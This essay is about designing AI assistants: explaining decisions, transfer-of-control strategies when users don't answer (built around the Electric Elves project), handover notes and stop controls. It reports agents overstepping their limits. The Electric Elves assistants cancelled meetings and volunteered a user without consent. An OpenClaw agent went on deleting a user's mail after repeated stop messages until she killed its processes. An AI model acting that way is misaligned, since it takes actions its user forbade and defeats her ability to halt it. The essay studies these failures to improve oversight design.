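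People may make better decisions if an assistant gives them less help at the right moment. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a research news release, describes a system by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos that decides how much advice to give each person on each case. It can show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold its answer, depending on the person's skill, how much they enjoy thinking a problem through, and how confident the underlying AI is. In two experiments, 316 and 964 participants chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those who used the version tuned for accuracy made significantly more accurate choices than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation.

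The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the system also varied whether people saw a recommendation at all. An assistant that has already acted can't withhold its decision. But in a monthly review of a few past invitations, it could let the manager decide first, as in a trial run, and then show what it did and why.

### Who opens an explanation

An explanation behind a link helps only the people who open it. Hüholt ran two experiments on this, with 393 and 492 participants. Each person saw a self-driving car facing an unavoidable accident and said what the car should do. They then saw what the AI decided and could open an explanation. Some participants saw an accident that would kill people, and the rest saw one that would only damage property.

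| | Opened the explanation: property damage | Opened the explanation: lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 88% | 85% |
| Second experiment | 85% | 86% |

Moral stakes made no clear difference to how often people opened the explanation overall. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with the AI were less likely to open the explanation when lives were at stake, but this pattern did not reappear in the second, which balanced agreement and disagreement more evenly.

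People's motives better predicted whether they opened the explanation. In the second experiment, each extra point on a seven-point scale of wanting to understand the situation accurately was associated with about three times the odds of opening it. When the AI had disagreed with them, each extra point of wanting to defend their own judgement was associated with less than half the odds. This link looked weaker when the AI had agreed, though that difference could be due to chance. Hüholt did not manipulate these motives, so the figures don't prove that the motives caused the choice.

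The high totals are probably a best case. Participants had to wait a minute and a half whether or not they opened the explanation, so opening it took no extra time. A manager with forty notifications may well skip it, like the busy practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey. The deciding reason should therefore be in the notice itself, where someone sure of her own judgement will see it without looking for it.

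### What explanation is for

People who value explanations for what they achieve draw different conclusions from these results than people who think explanations are owed regardless. Their disagreement is separate from whether the law gives anyone a right to an explanation.

The case for owing an explanation rests on respect. Someone who turns Daniel away without a reason treats him as an item to sort rather than a person who can understand a reason and answer it. Similarly, a court that announced only its verdicts would wrong the losing side even if every verdict were correct. On this view, the duty to explain remains despite the finding that explanations don't improve accuracy. The explanation must also be true, because an invented reason manipulates Daniel while appearing to take him seriously, which is worse than silence.

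One could object that a reason shows Daniel little respect if software writes it in a second and the manager never sees it. Defenders can answer that the duty is hers, and that she meets it by choosing rules she would be willing to defend to Daniel in person and by letting him know which one applied.

Those who would rather verify and contest decisions can cite most of the evidence above. Models' explanations leave out things that influenced the decision, people accept persuasive reasons for wrong decisions, and some never open the explanation. It would be safer to spend the effort on records, on tests that change one fact at a time, and on a button for asking the manager to decide again. If she looks at Daniel's invitation herself, he can get the right outcome even when the assistant's explanation was false or missing.

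But Daniel needs to know the grounds for a decision before he can contest it well. If he isn't told about the agenda, he might use his appeal to argue that prices are urgent. According to Hüholt, the usual argument for transparency is that knowing the reasons and criteria lets people question and challenge a decision. Verification also helps only people who can do it, and Daniel has no access to the records.

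The two views differ on whether to explain a decision once nobody can change the outcome. If Thursday has passed and Daniel has left the company, an appeal is useless to him and he has no future invitations to improve. Only the argument from respect still gives the manager a reason to tell him why. An explanation seems right for a rejected job applicant, who will wonder about the decision for months, but excessive for a missed meeting about prices.

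They should agree about the harder case in which a model made the choice and no record shows why. A provider could have the model write a fluent reason that would satisfy most people who asked, but the reason might be false, so it would neither show respect nor help anyone verify the decision. Daniel is better off being told that the assistant accepted another meeting for that hour, that its records don't show why it preferred that one, and that the manager will look at his invitation if he asks.

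## Handing a decision back when the person may not answer

The manager may be asleep, on a plane or in another meeting when her assistant hands a decision back, and if she never sees the handback, nobody makes the decision. Telling Daniel that she will look at his invitation helps him only if she does. The calculation of when an assistant should ask also assumed that every question gets an answer. The fullest account of this problem comes from Electric Elves, a project that gave a research office software assistants in 2000.

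### An office full of Fridays

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the system they built at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each assistant worked for one person and was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) count almost a dozen assistants in *Electric Elves*, an account of what went wrong.

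A Friday tracked its user's location through her workstation and, for some users, a GPS receiver attached to a Palm handheld organiser. If she was going to be late for a meeting, it could postpone the meeting by telling the other Fridays, which told their users. It could also order her lunch and volunteer her to present at the group's research meeting. The Fridays bid for each presentation in an auction by stating whether their users were able and willing to speak, and a software auctioneer or the group's leader chose the speaker.

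The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and a Friday usually made at least half of the delays without asking. Software chose the speaker in five of seven auctions. People ordered so many lunches through the software that the owner of a local Subway restaurant wondered about marketing to computers, and they almost stopped emailing one another about late meetings.

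### Two decision trees and a timer

In the first design, each Friday learned when to ask its user before acting. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts, such as the time of the meeting, the number of people attending and the user's location. It asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to learn two decision trees, each a series of simple tests leading to a choice. One tree chose an action, and the other chose whether to take that action or ask first.

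In an early trial, *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) tested the design on five people for two weeks and reported results for two of them. One user's assistant stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and that user let it make every decision. The other user chose something different for almost every meeting, so the assistant kept guessing wrong and got no authority. Both outcomes seem sensible, but the assistants learned from questions that people had answered, so they had little chance to learn what to do when someone didn't answer.

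In daily use, a Friday that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for a reply, while the other people sat in the meeting room wondering whether to start. The researchers added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, her Friday acted on its own. This helped at first, but once the system ran around the clock it led to four serious failures:

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled his meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
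- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It had again generalised from a few examples, and it acted when he did not answer in time.

### What the timer got wrong

Scerri and colleagues blame the rigid choice between asking and acting. An assistant that asks once and waits cannot proceed if the person doesn't answer. The timer is a poor solution because it returns the decision to software already judged unfit to make it. If Pynadath's Friday asked him because it could not determine whether the weekly meeting should go ahead, waiting five minutes would not make it any more able to decide.

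A fixed time limit also fails to account for how long people take to reply. On average, users answered a window on their workstation in five minutes, a message on a Palm organiser in an hour, and a question about giving a presentation in two days. Scerri and colleagues assume that a reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment. On that assumption, a five-minute timer would catch 63% of replies at a workstation, 8% of those on a Palm and only 0.2% of those about presentations, so Tambe's silence was almost no evidence of whether he wanted to speak.

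The timer was only part of the problem, because the 50 delays also came from a rule that the Friday had learned and applied correctly. Each delay was reasonable on its own, since five more minutes barely inconvenienced the others, but together they added up to about four hours. A single long delay would have been much less annoying, but the Friday could only have discovered that by planning several steps ahead.

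### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues' solution was to plan the whole sequence before asking. A transfer-of-control strategy specifies who holds the decision, for how long, and what happens if they do not make it. In their notation, H means the human has the decision and A means the assistant makes it. H(5)A means "ask her, wait up to five minutes, then let the assistant decide", which is the timer that failed. H alone means asking and waiting forever.

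The strategy can also include a delaying action, D, which changes the arrangements with other people to make more time. For example, the assistant could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes or place a free hold on an airline seat. Under H(5)DH(5)A, the assistant asks the user, postpones the meeting if she hasn't answered after five minutes, gives her another five minutes, and then makes the decision itself if she still hasn't answered.

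Four quantities determine how good a strategy is:

- how good a decision each person or program would make, allowing for the cost of mistakes
- how likely each of them is to respond by a given time
- how much it costs everyone to wait
- how much a delaying action costs, and how much waiting it saves

For a strategy that asks the human and lets the assistant decide at time *T*, the expected utility is:

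EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × [*h*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*a*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

Here *P*(*t*) describes how likely her reply is to arrive at time *t*, *h*(*t*) is the value of her decision, *a*(*T*) is the value of the assistant's, *W* is the cost of waiting so far, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that she has not replied by *T*. For each moment at which she might answer, the formula multiplies the probability of an answer then by the value of her decision minus the cost of waiting, and it adds up the results. It then adds the probability that she has not replied by *T*, multiplied by the value of the assistant's decision minus the cost of waiting until then. A delaying action subtracts its own cost and sets the waiting clock back.

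### A worked example

Suppose six people are waiting for a manager to join a meeting, and her assistant needs a decision on whether to start without her. Her decision is worth 100 points and the assistant's 40. By waiting, the group loses a total of 10 points after five minutes, 30 after ten, and 60 if nobody ever decides. Postponing the meeting loses 15 points but prevents further losses from waiting. When she is at her desk, she replies within five minutes with probability 0.6 and in the next five with probability 0.25. When she is out, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05.

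To keep the arithmetic simple, each reply counts as arriving at the end of its five minutes. If the manager is at her desk, H(5)DH(5)A is then worth:

0.6 × (100 − 10) + 0.25 × (100 − 10 − 15) + 0.15 × (40 − 10 − 15) = 75

| Strategy | Manager at her desk | Manager out |
|---|---|---|
| A: the assistant decides at once | 40 | 40 |
| H: ask and wait forever | 62.5 | −38.5 |
| H(5)A: ask, then decide after five minutes | 66 | 36 |
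| H(5)DH(5)A: ask, postpone, wait again, then decide | 75 | 25.5 |

The longest strategy is best when the person is at her desk, but when she is out the assistant should decide at once, because asking mostly wastes time. An assistant that always followed just one of these strategies would do badly in one of the two situations.

Most of the advantage over the simple timer comes from giving her longer to reply. Waiting ten minutes without postponing, H(10)A, is worth 73, so postponing adds 2 points. Postponing would stop being worthwhile if its penalty were more than 20.

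The example also shows how the weekly meeting came to be cancelled. Suppose the assistant might cancel a meeting that should go ahead, so that its decision is worth −200 on average. The value of letting it decide after five minutes, H(5)A, then falls to −30, while waiting forever is still worth 62.5. Postponing the meeting after five minutes and leaving the decision with her, H(5)DH, is better than both, at 69. Someone who sets a timer because a long wait seems bad can easily choose H(5)A when waiting forever would be better, if she doesn't consider how bad the assistant's decision might be.

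### When to take the decision back

Scerri and colleagues proved three results about such strategies. The assistant should eventually take a decision back if waiting longer would do more harm, on average, than the human's better decision would make up for. A delaying action is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from waiting than it causes. No single number of delaying actions is best in every situation.

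Delaying helps most when a reply is moderately likely. The extra time makes little difference if a manager is about to answer anyway, or is on a plane and can't reply.

Suppose each minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply never changes. Under the rule about taking decisions back, an assistant that was right to ask should then wait forever, because its position is the same after an hour as it was at the start. In practice, the chance of a reply falls as the silence continues, because silence is evidence that the person is away. For example, suppose a manager is equally likely to be at her desk or out with her Palm, and replies from each place as quickly as the Elves' users did on average. After five minutes of silence, the probability that she is at her desk has fallen from 50% to 29%. The Fridays could avoid some of this guesswork because they tracked where their users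 were, though tracking had drawbacks of its own.

### The Fridays that planned ahead

The researchers used a Markov decision process to choose a strategy for each meeting. This is a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each next situation, and a reward or penalty for each step. A standard algorithm then finds the action with the best long-run result in every situation. A Friday's model had 2,800 situations per meeting, which combined facts such as the time left, the user's location and earlier delays. It also included a penalty for contacting the user, which was larger for a phone call than for a window on her screen. The model limited each meeting to three delays to prevent another series of 50.

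The output is more flexible than a fixed sequence such as H(5)A because it specifies the next action for wherever the user is. For one kind of meeting, the Friday would ask its user, wait if she didn't respond, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if she still hadn't arrived.

Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again after this change. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since they compared the system before and after the change without a control group. Tambe and Pynadath were also users of the system they were evaluating, and the researchers note that subjective feedback made it hard to tell whether decisions were the best possible.

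Their calculations fit the general pattern in the worked example. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding at once was worth 14.8, asking and then deciding was worth 41.9, and adding a postponement raised this to 42.05. When the user was away from the department and would mainly listen at a large meeting, asking first was worth no more than deciding at once. Waiting forever led to large losses in every case, with values from −277 down to negative numbers with 17 zeros. The sizes of those losses mean little because they follow from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially.

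The researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When waiting did little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable person and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it was best to give that person a short time to decide and then let the software decide. Strategies with more transfers were useful mainly between these two extremes.

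An earlier experiment by Goodrich and colleagues with remotely controlled robots gives some outside support to Scerri and colleagues' model. Robots that could do more for themselves lost less performance when their operators neglected them, and the model produced curves of a similar shape. But Scerri and colleagues fitted the model after seeing the results, so the match shows that the model can describe the pattern, not that it would have predicted it.

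A simple rule is sometimes enough. The presentation auctions varied so little from week to week that the researchers could replace the decision process with three lines of code that asked the group's leader and then decided. In three past auctions, the short program would have closed the bidding at roughly the same time as the full one. A designer probably doesn't need a model with 2,800 situations either if users always reply at about the same speed and the questions are about equally important.

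The model treats each decision separately, but someone with ten questions on her phone is less likely to answer any of them promptly, as Scerri and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that a reply is correct, even if the person was not ready to decide.

### Rules that users could add

The calculations depend on estimates that may be wrong, and users often knew more about their own habits than the designers did. The researchers therefore let users add safety constraints, which forbid or require particular actions or situations. Some users forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime. A user could also require her Friday to ask before taking any action in the last five minutes before a meeting, if it had already told colleagues whether she was coming.

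The software applied these constraints to whole plans. If a user forbade a situation, her Friday also had to avoid any earlier action that might lead to it. Such a constraint gives a firmer guarantee than a large penalty in the reward function, which a big enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh.

Constraints could not replace planning. Combining all the users' rules gave only ten different constraints. Together they ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 situations and still left the Friday an average of between two and three possible actions in each of the rest. No single user was able or willing to write all ten. An "always ask" rule also doesn't cover the hardest case, when nobody answers.

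### Privacy, manners and changing behaviour

To estimate whether someone would answer or arrive on time, the Fridays had to track that person's location. They posted their users' locations on a web page, which colleagues often checked to find one another. Users felt they had lost some privacy, and they also worried about the card numbers that the Fridays used to order lunch. Even a notice that a meeting will start late reveals that someone is not where they are expected to be.

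People also changed their behaviour to suit the software. Some arrived a minute or two early so that their Friday would not mistakenly treat them as late and delay the meeting for everyone. A person who knows that the software will postpone the meeting might instead stop hurrying, since an automatic notice saves them from apologising. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and failures involving AI, lists *Electric Elves* under the title "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

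The users' unease when their assistants changed behaviour is partly a result of good planning. A Friday assistant that asks its user when she is in her office and acts alone when she is out is following a consistent policy, but it may seem inconsistent to her if it asks on Monday and not on Tuesday. One sentence in the notice would help, such as "I didn't wait for you because you were away from your desk and six people were in the room".

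### What silence means to current assistants

Several current products still use H(*t*)A. Google's coding agent Jules shows the user a plan and waits for approval, but according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away. Cognition's coding agent Devin waits thirty seconds by default before proceeding with its plan, though users can change the setting. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is level 6, where the user has a limited time to veto, even though it appears on screen as a request for approval.

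If these users replied as slowly as the Elves' users did at their workstations, only about 10% of their replies would arrive within thirty seconds. The true share may be much higher, because people who have just given a coding agent a task are probably still watching the screen. But the people who most need a second chance are those who have stepped away.

Proceeding without an answer can still be reasonable for code, which is usually easy to restore, but it would be a bad default for a purchase or a letter. A setting in Gamecraft, a smaller product, is harder to defend because it lets the agent answer its own question without getting the information it lacked. If the user has switched the setting on, a countdown appears when the agent asks a question, and when it ends, the agent picks the first answer the AI suggested. The countdown lasts 60 seconds unless the user changes it.

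Two companies have tried to improve the decision made when the person doesn't answer. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (January 2026) announced a second agent that criticises and refines every plan that no human has to approve. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates but doesn't say how it measured this. The second agent addresses the Elves' problem directly, because the decision no longer returns unchanged to the program that made the plan, but a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

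Cognition's Devin 2.1 waits for approval when it is unsure about its plan; otherwise it proceeds and accepts feedback later. This is close to what Scerri and colleagues recommend, because the assistant keeps a decision only when it expects to decide well. The approach works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong, but the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were badly overconfident.

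Other products treat silence as a refusal. By default, OpenClaw blocks a command that needs approval if no approval screen is reachable, according to *Exec approvals*, its documentation for commands that the agent runs on a user's computer. If a screen is reachable but no decision arrives before the timeout, OpenClaw reports a denial caused by the timeout. It can also tell the agent that the command did not run, so that the agent stops waiting for a result. In planning mode, Notion's agent makes no edits until the user approves the plan. xAI keeps the review of a finished plan even when the user has switched on automatic approval for other actions.

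Treating silence as a refusal can rule out the more cautious option. The code editor Cursor asks the user before its agent switches into another mode, including Plan mode, in which the agent plans before making changes. According to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, the request expires after 15 seconds. If the user is working in another window at the time, the agent receives a rejection even though she never clicked anything. System notifications can alert her but don't extend the time limit.

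Cursor's message to the agent is also false, and an assistant that learns from refusals might conclude from it that this user dislikes plans. Such an assistant should record refusals separately from requests the user didn't answer.

Delays and second contacts seem less common in these products. Cloudflare's guide for agent developers comes closest. It describes an approval request that can stay open for seven days, after which the system can either reject it automatically or escalate it to someone else, which adds another H to the strategy. These products are mostly tools for programmers and office workers, so they give little evidence of what a travel or household assistant would do. But they show that the basic lesson of 2000, to plan for getting no answer, is now built in as a standard setting. The lesson about the quality of the decision made after the timeout has been adopted less widely.

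### Writing a rule for silence

A mandate should state what happens if the user doesn't answer each kind of question, because the safe default varies. A safe default keeps the most options open and does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong.

| Question | If nobody answers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| May I delete these old files? | Keep them | Keeping them costs almost nothing |
| Should I accept the landlord's rent increase? | Send nothing, and ask again before his deadline | An acceptance is hard to take back |
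| Are you coming to the meeting? | Tell the others there is no answer and let them start | Cancelling would affect everyone |
| May I book a flight that means an overnight stay? | Book it if she can cancel free of charge | Doing nothing could lose the last seat |

Following the meeting row would have prevented the worst of the Elves' failures. Pynadath's colleagues only needed to know that he hadn't replied, and his Friday could have reported that without making any judgement about whether the weekly meeting should take place.

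A full strategy for the traveller in Lisbon might look like this. At 22:00 the assistant learns that her flight is cancelled and that the only affordable seat is on a flight at 07:00 the next morning. The airline will hold the seat for free until 23:00.

1. At 22:00, the assistant takes the hold and sends her a message with the price, the departure time, and what it will do at 22:55 if she hasn't answered.
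2. At 22:15, it phones her, because a second message to a silenced phone would probably go unread too.
3. At 22:35, it asks her sister, whom she has named in the mandate as someone who may decide for her.
4. At 22:55, it books the seat if the ticket is refundable and within her spending limit. Otherwise it lets the hold lapse.

In the notation, with S for the sister, this is DH(15)H(20)S(20)A. In the last step, the assistant carries out a choice the traveller made when she wrote the mandate, so it doesn't have to guess at 22:55 whether she would rather sleep in Lisbon. This is an important difference from the similar step that failed in 2000.

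The phone call disturbs the manager, and the worked example shows roughly when it is still worthwhile. Suppose she is at her desk and a call raises the chance of a reply in the second five minutes from 0.25 to 0.30. H(5)DH(5)A would then gain 3 points. The assistant would call only in the 40% of cases where she had missed the first question, so the call would be worth making if it annoyed her by less than 7.5 points (3 ÷ 0.4).

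The deadline should depend on when the default stops being possible, which is why the traveller's assistant acts at 22:55 rather than five minutes after asking. Knowing whether she has seen the question also helps. Scerri and colleagues point out that an assistant that hands over a decision by email may have no confirmation that anyone has read the message. If her phone shows that she opened the message, she may still be deciding, and giving her another ten minutes could be more useful than calling her sister.

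The assistant also needs a rule for late answers. A traveller may wake at midnight and tap "yes" to a 140-euro fare that has since risen to 260 euros. OpenClaw handles the equivalent problem by tying each approval to the exact command the user saw and rejecting the run if the command has changed. A travel assistant should likewise ask again if the flight or the price has changed.

Ordinary trials are likely to miss mistakes in how an assistant handles unanswered questions, because participants tend to answer. A designer can look for these mistakes by setting up a test account, giving the assistant a day's work and ignoring every question. At the end of the day, the designer can see what the assistant bought, sent, cancelled or left undone, and whether the assistant recorded that nobody replied.

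## Taking over a task that is already running

When an assistant hands a task back, the person may not know enough to decide what to do next. Suppose she opens her phone and finds a half-finished booking, a seat on hold and a question from the assistant. She has control, since nothing more will happen without her, but she may not know what the assistant has already paid for or whom it has told. She has the same problem when she takes over on her own initiative because something looks wrong.

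### Why control can be hard to use

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about chemical plants and similar processes, explains why taking over is difficult. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. When little happens, even a motivated person can't watch well for much more than half an hour. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than for routine running but now get less practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, which an operator who has to step in suddenly can't do.

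A manager whose assistant answers her easy invitations is in a similar position. The assistant hands the awkward ones back to her, but she hasn't seen the easy ones, which would have given her a sense of what her month is like.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people work on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions, and varied how much of the decision it left to them. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide. They also had poorer situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is going on and what it implies. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris mainly blamed the shift from working on the problem to passively following it, since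 people who kept more of the decision lost less awareness.

A person can therefore be out of practice, out of date, or both. Good information at the moment of takeover helps her catch up, but it won't restore a skill she has lost.

### Takeover times in automated driving

Researchers have measured readiness most thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of cars that could at least steer and control their own speed under supervision. Takeover time is how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request or a critical event. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), gives the average of the mean times across studies as 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with means between 0.83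 and 3.10 seconds.

The range of response times matters more than the average. Drivers in the meta-analysis responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no device in their hands and no visual side task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were also quicker if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

Drivers who get more warning respond later, but they still gain time. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), earlier meta-analyses found that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. A driver who gets ten seconds instead of five would respond 1 to 1.5 seconds later and still gain at least 3.5 seconds.

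Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that these numbers are means, that individual drivers could take much longer, and that collisions happen among the outliers. They also stress that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over and not how well, so a quick takeover could still be unsafe.

### From the road to the office

Most office and household decisions, such as rebooking a flight, allow minutes or hours rather than 2.72 seconds, so a person has time to read, check and think. But people absorbed in something else probably still respond more slowly, and a silent badge on a screen is probably still a poor way to reach them.

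A user who is given more time to take over a task may still not have enough. Suppose an airline will hold a seat until 23:00, and the traveller needs ten minutes to understand the situation and five to book. The assistant has to return control by 22:45. If it waits until 22:55 because the hold is still valid, she won't have time to make the decision properly.

In other respects the driver is better off. Most of what she needs to know is visible through the windscreen, and she can recover much of it by looking up for a few seconds. A user who takes over a half-finished trip from her assistant needs information that is spread across an airline's database, a hotel's inbox and the memory of a colleague who expects to meet her at noon. She can't see any of this unless someone writes it down, and nothing will alert her to the parts she forgets to ask about.

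A driver also has only one car to take over, whereas an assistant might hand back a flight booking, a letter to the landlord and a supplier renewal within a few minutes of one another. If each takes ten minutes to understand and all three are due in 15 minutes, the user can handle only one of them well. The assistant should keep track of what else is waiting for her and hand some tasks back sooner, or get a deadline extended before asking her to take over.

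### A handover note

A note that returns a task should tell the person what she asked for, what the assistant has done, what she can't undo, what is pending and by when, why control is returning, and what she can do next. Here is one for a half-finished booking, sent at 16:40 on Wednesday 14 October:

> I need you to choose a return flight from Madrid by 18:00 today. On Monday you asked me to book flights and a hotel for the workshop there on 21 and 22 October, spending at most 240 euros on flights. I bought the outbound flight for 96 euros, which lands at 11:40 on the 21st, and told Ana, the organiser, when you arrive. I can't undo either step: the ticket is non-refundable and Ana has read the message. The hotel hasn't answered my request for one night, so you have no room yet. The airline is holding a seat home at 16:10 on the 22nd, for 88 euros, until 18:00 today. To catch that flight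 you would have to leave the workshop at about 14:00. It ends at 17:00, and I don't know whether you need to stay. You could (1) take the 16:10 flight, which brings the total for flights to 184 euros; (2) take the 20:30 flight for 171 euros, which brings the total to 267 euros, 27 over your limit; or (3) fly home the next morning for 74 euros and pay about 110 euros for a second night. If you do nothing, the hold ends, you have no flight home, and I won't book anything else.

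The note puts the deadline first because a locked phone may show only one line. It also separates "done" from "pending", the distinction a careless summary is most likely to get wrong. An assistant could easily write "I've arranged the hotel" when nobody has answered its request, and she might not learn this until she reaches the reception desk.

As in a preview, ordinary code should fill in the amounts, times and confirmation numbers from receipts. If nobody knows whether a step succeeded, the note should say so. For example, if the connection broke while the assistant was paying, the note should say that the payment may or may not have gone through and that she shouldn't pay again until she has checked with the airline.

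This layout is untested, but you can try it quickly by giving the note to someone who hasn't followed the task, taking it away after a minute, and asking what the user has already paid for, what happens at 18:00 and whether she has a hotel room. A wrong answer to the last question means the note needs rewriting.

### The inbox that kept emptying

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, is the researcher Yan mentions whose agent ignored an instruction to confirm before acting. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces her account from 23 February and describes her screenshot. She had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to, but it began running commands to delete old mail in bulk.

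At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

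Yue said her inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to shorten its record of the conversation to fit the model's limits, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake" to move to her real inbox after a trial on a small "toy" one. Such a trial is unlikely to reveal a failure that appears only above a certain size.

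Some retellings go beyond the evidence. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford saying that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but one command in the screenshot was for mail older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. It also moved messages to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover them. Krebs on Security (2026) tells the same story but also relies on Yue's posts, and compaction is her own diagnosis.

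There were two failures. A limit existed only as text in the conversation, so it could disappear from it. A stop command also arrived as one more message in the same conversation, and fixing the limit would not have solved that problem.

Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw widened the set of phrases that stop the agent, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The additions include "do not do that" and "stop openclaw", which is now accepted with exclamation marks. The notes don't mention Yue, but all three of her messages are among the phrases listed in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. This is a real improvement, but a phrase stops the agent only when it is the whole message. "Stop, that's my work account" isn't on the list, so by default it would only steer the run, and it would reach the model at its next step. To end a background process, the user has to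 ask the agent to kill it, which works only if the agent is still doing what she asks.

### What a stop control has to do

A stop control should be a button that ordinary code handles, with no language model interpreting what the user meant. It should work from the user's phone, from another computer and from a web page that the user can open on a borrowed device. Its code should run in a separate process from the assistant, so that the button still works if the assistant freezes.

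The assistant may be partway through a task when the user presses the stop button. Halting immediately is right for a bulk deletion, but it can be wrong for a booking change if the assistant has given up the old seat and not yet confirmed the new one.

| State of the action | What the stop control should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Cancel it, along with anything scheduled or passed to other agents | A hotel booking planned for tonight |
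| Running, safe to interrupt | Halt at once | Deleting emails one by one |
| Running, unsafe to interrupt | Finish the shortest step that leaves things in order, then halt | Confirming a payment already sent |
| Finished, reversible | Leave it and offer to undo it | A refundable ticket |
| Finished, irreversible | Report it and suggest a repair | A message that Ana has read |

Designers have to sort actions into these rows in advance, because an assistant that decides during a task which steps are unsafe to interrupt could label nearly all of them unsafe. Some limits are beyond any designer's control. *Panic Stop*, from the documentation of GoClaw, another assistant with emergency phrases, lists network requests that have already been sent as a limitation.

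Stopping an assistant does not remove its access to the user's email and card, which it can use again after a restart or when a scheduled task launches it. The stop control should therefore also revoke that access at the email provider, the airline and the bank. In Yue's case, this would probably have worked even while the agent kept running, because the mailbox would have rejected its commands. But the user may not want to cut off everything because of one bad booking, so it makes sense to offer both "pause this task" and "stop everything and remove access".

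Speed limits make any stop control more useful. An assistant that deletes two messages a second would delete 360 in the three minutes between Yue's first question and her last message, but only 60 if it were capped at 20 a minute. The cap causes little inconvenience, because few people are in a hurry to empty an inbox.

Undoing an action is hard when later actions depend on it. If the assistant moved a meeting, told 12 guests and released the room, moving the meeting back leaves the guests with the wrong time and possibly without a room. The undo screen should list the later actions that depend on the original one, and the assistant should reverse them starting with the most recent, sending a correction for any message it can't recall. A thirty-second undo window is long enough to fix a typing error, but it doesn't help if the assistant sends a message while the user is asleep.

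A designer can test this with a long, harmless task in a test account. She starts the task, presses stop from a phone and counts the actions that still go through. Then she restarts the assistant and checks that it can no longer get into the account.

### How people supervise as they gain experience

The best data on when people step in come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Experienced users interrupt around 9% of turns, while people with around 10 sessions interrupt 5%.

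Anthropic's interpretation is that users change their oversight strategy as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. If that is right, oversight becomes more selective and may improve, because harmless steps no longer take up people's attention.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps run without intervening, which suggests that people oversee agents less as they get comfortable.

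Neither the 90% figure nor the 9% figure shows how well people supervise, because Anthropic doesn't report how many turns needed an interruption. People who interrupt 9% of turns are supervising perfectly if those are the only turns that go wrong, but they miss most of the problems if 30% go wrong. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt more.

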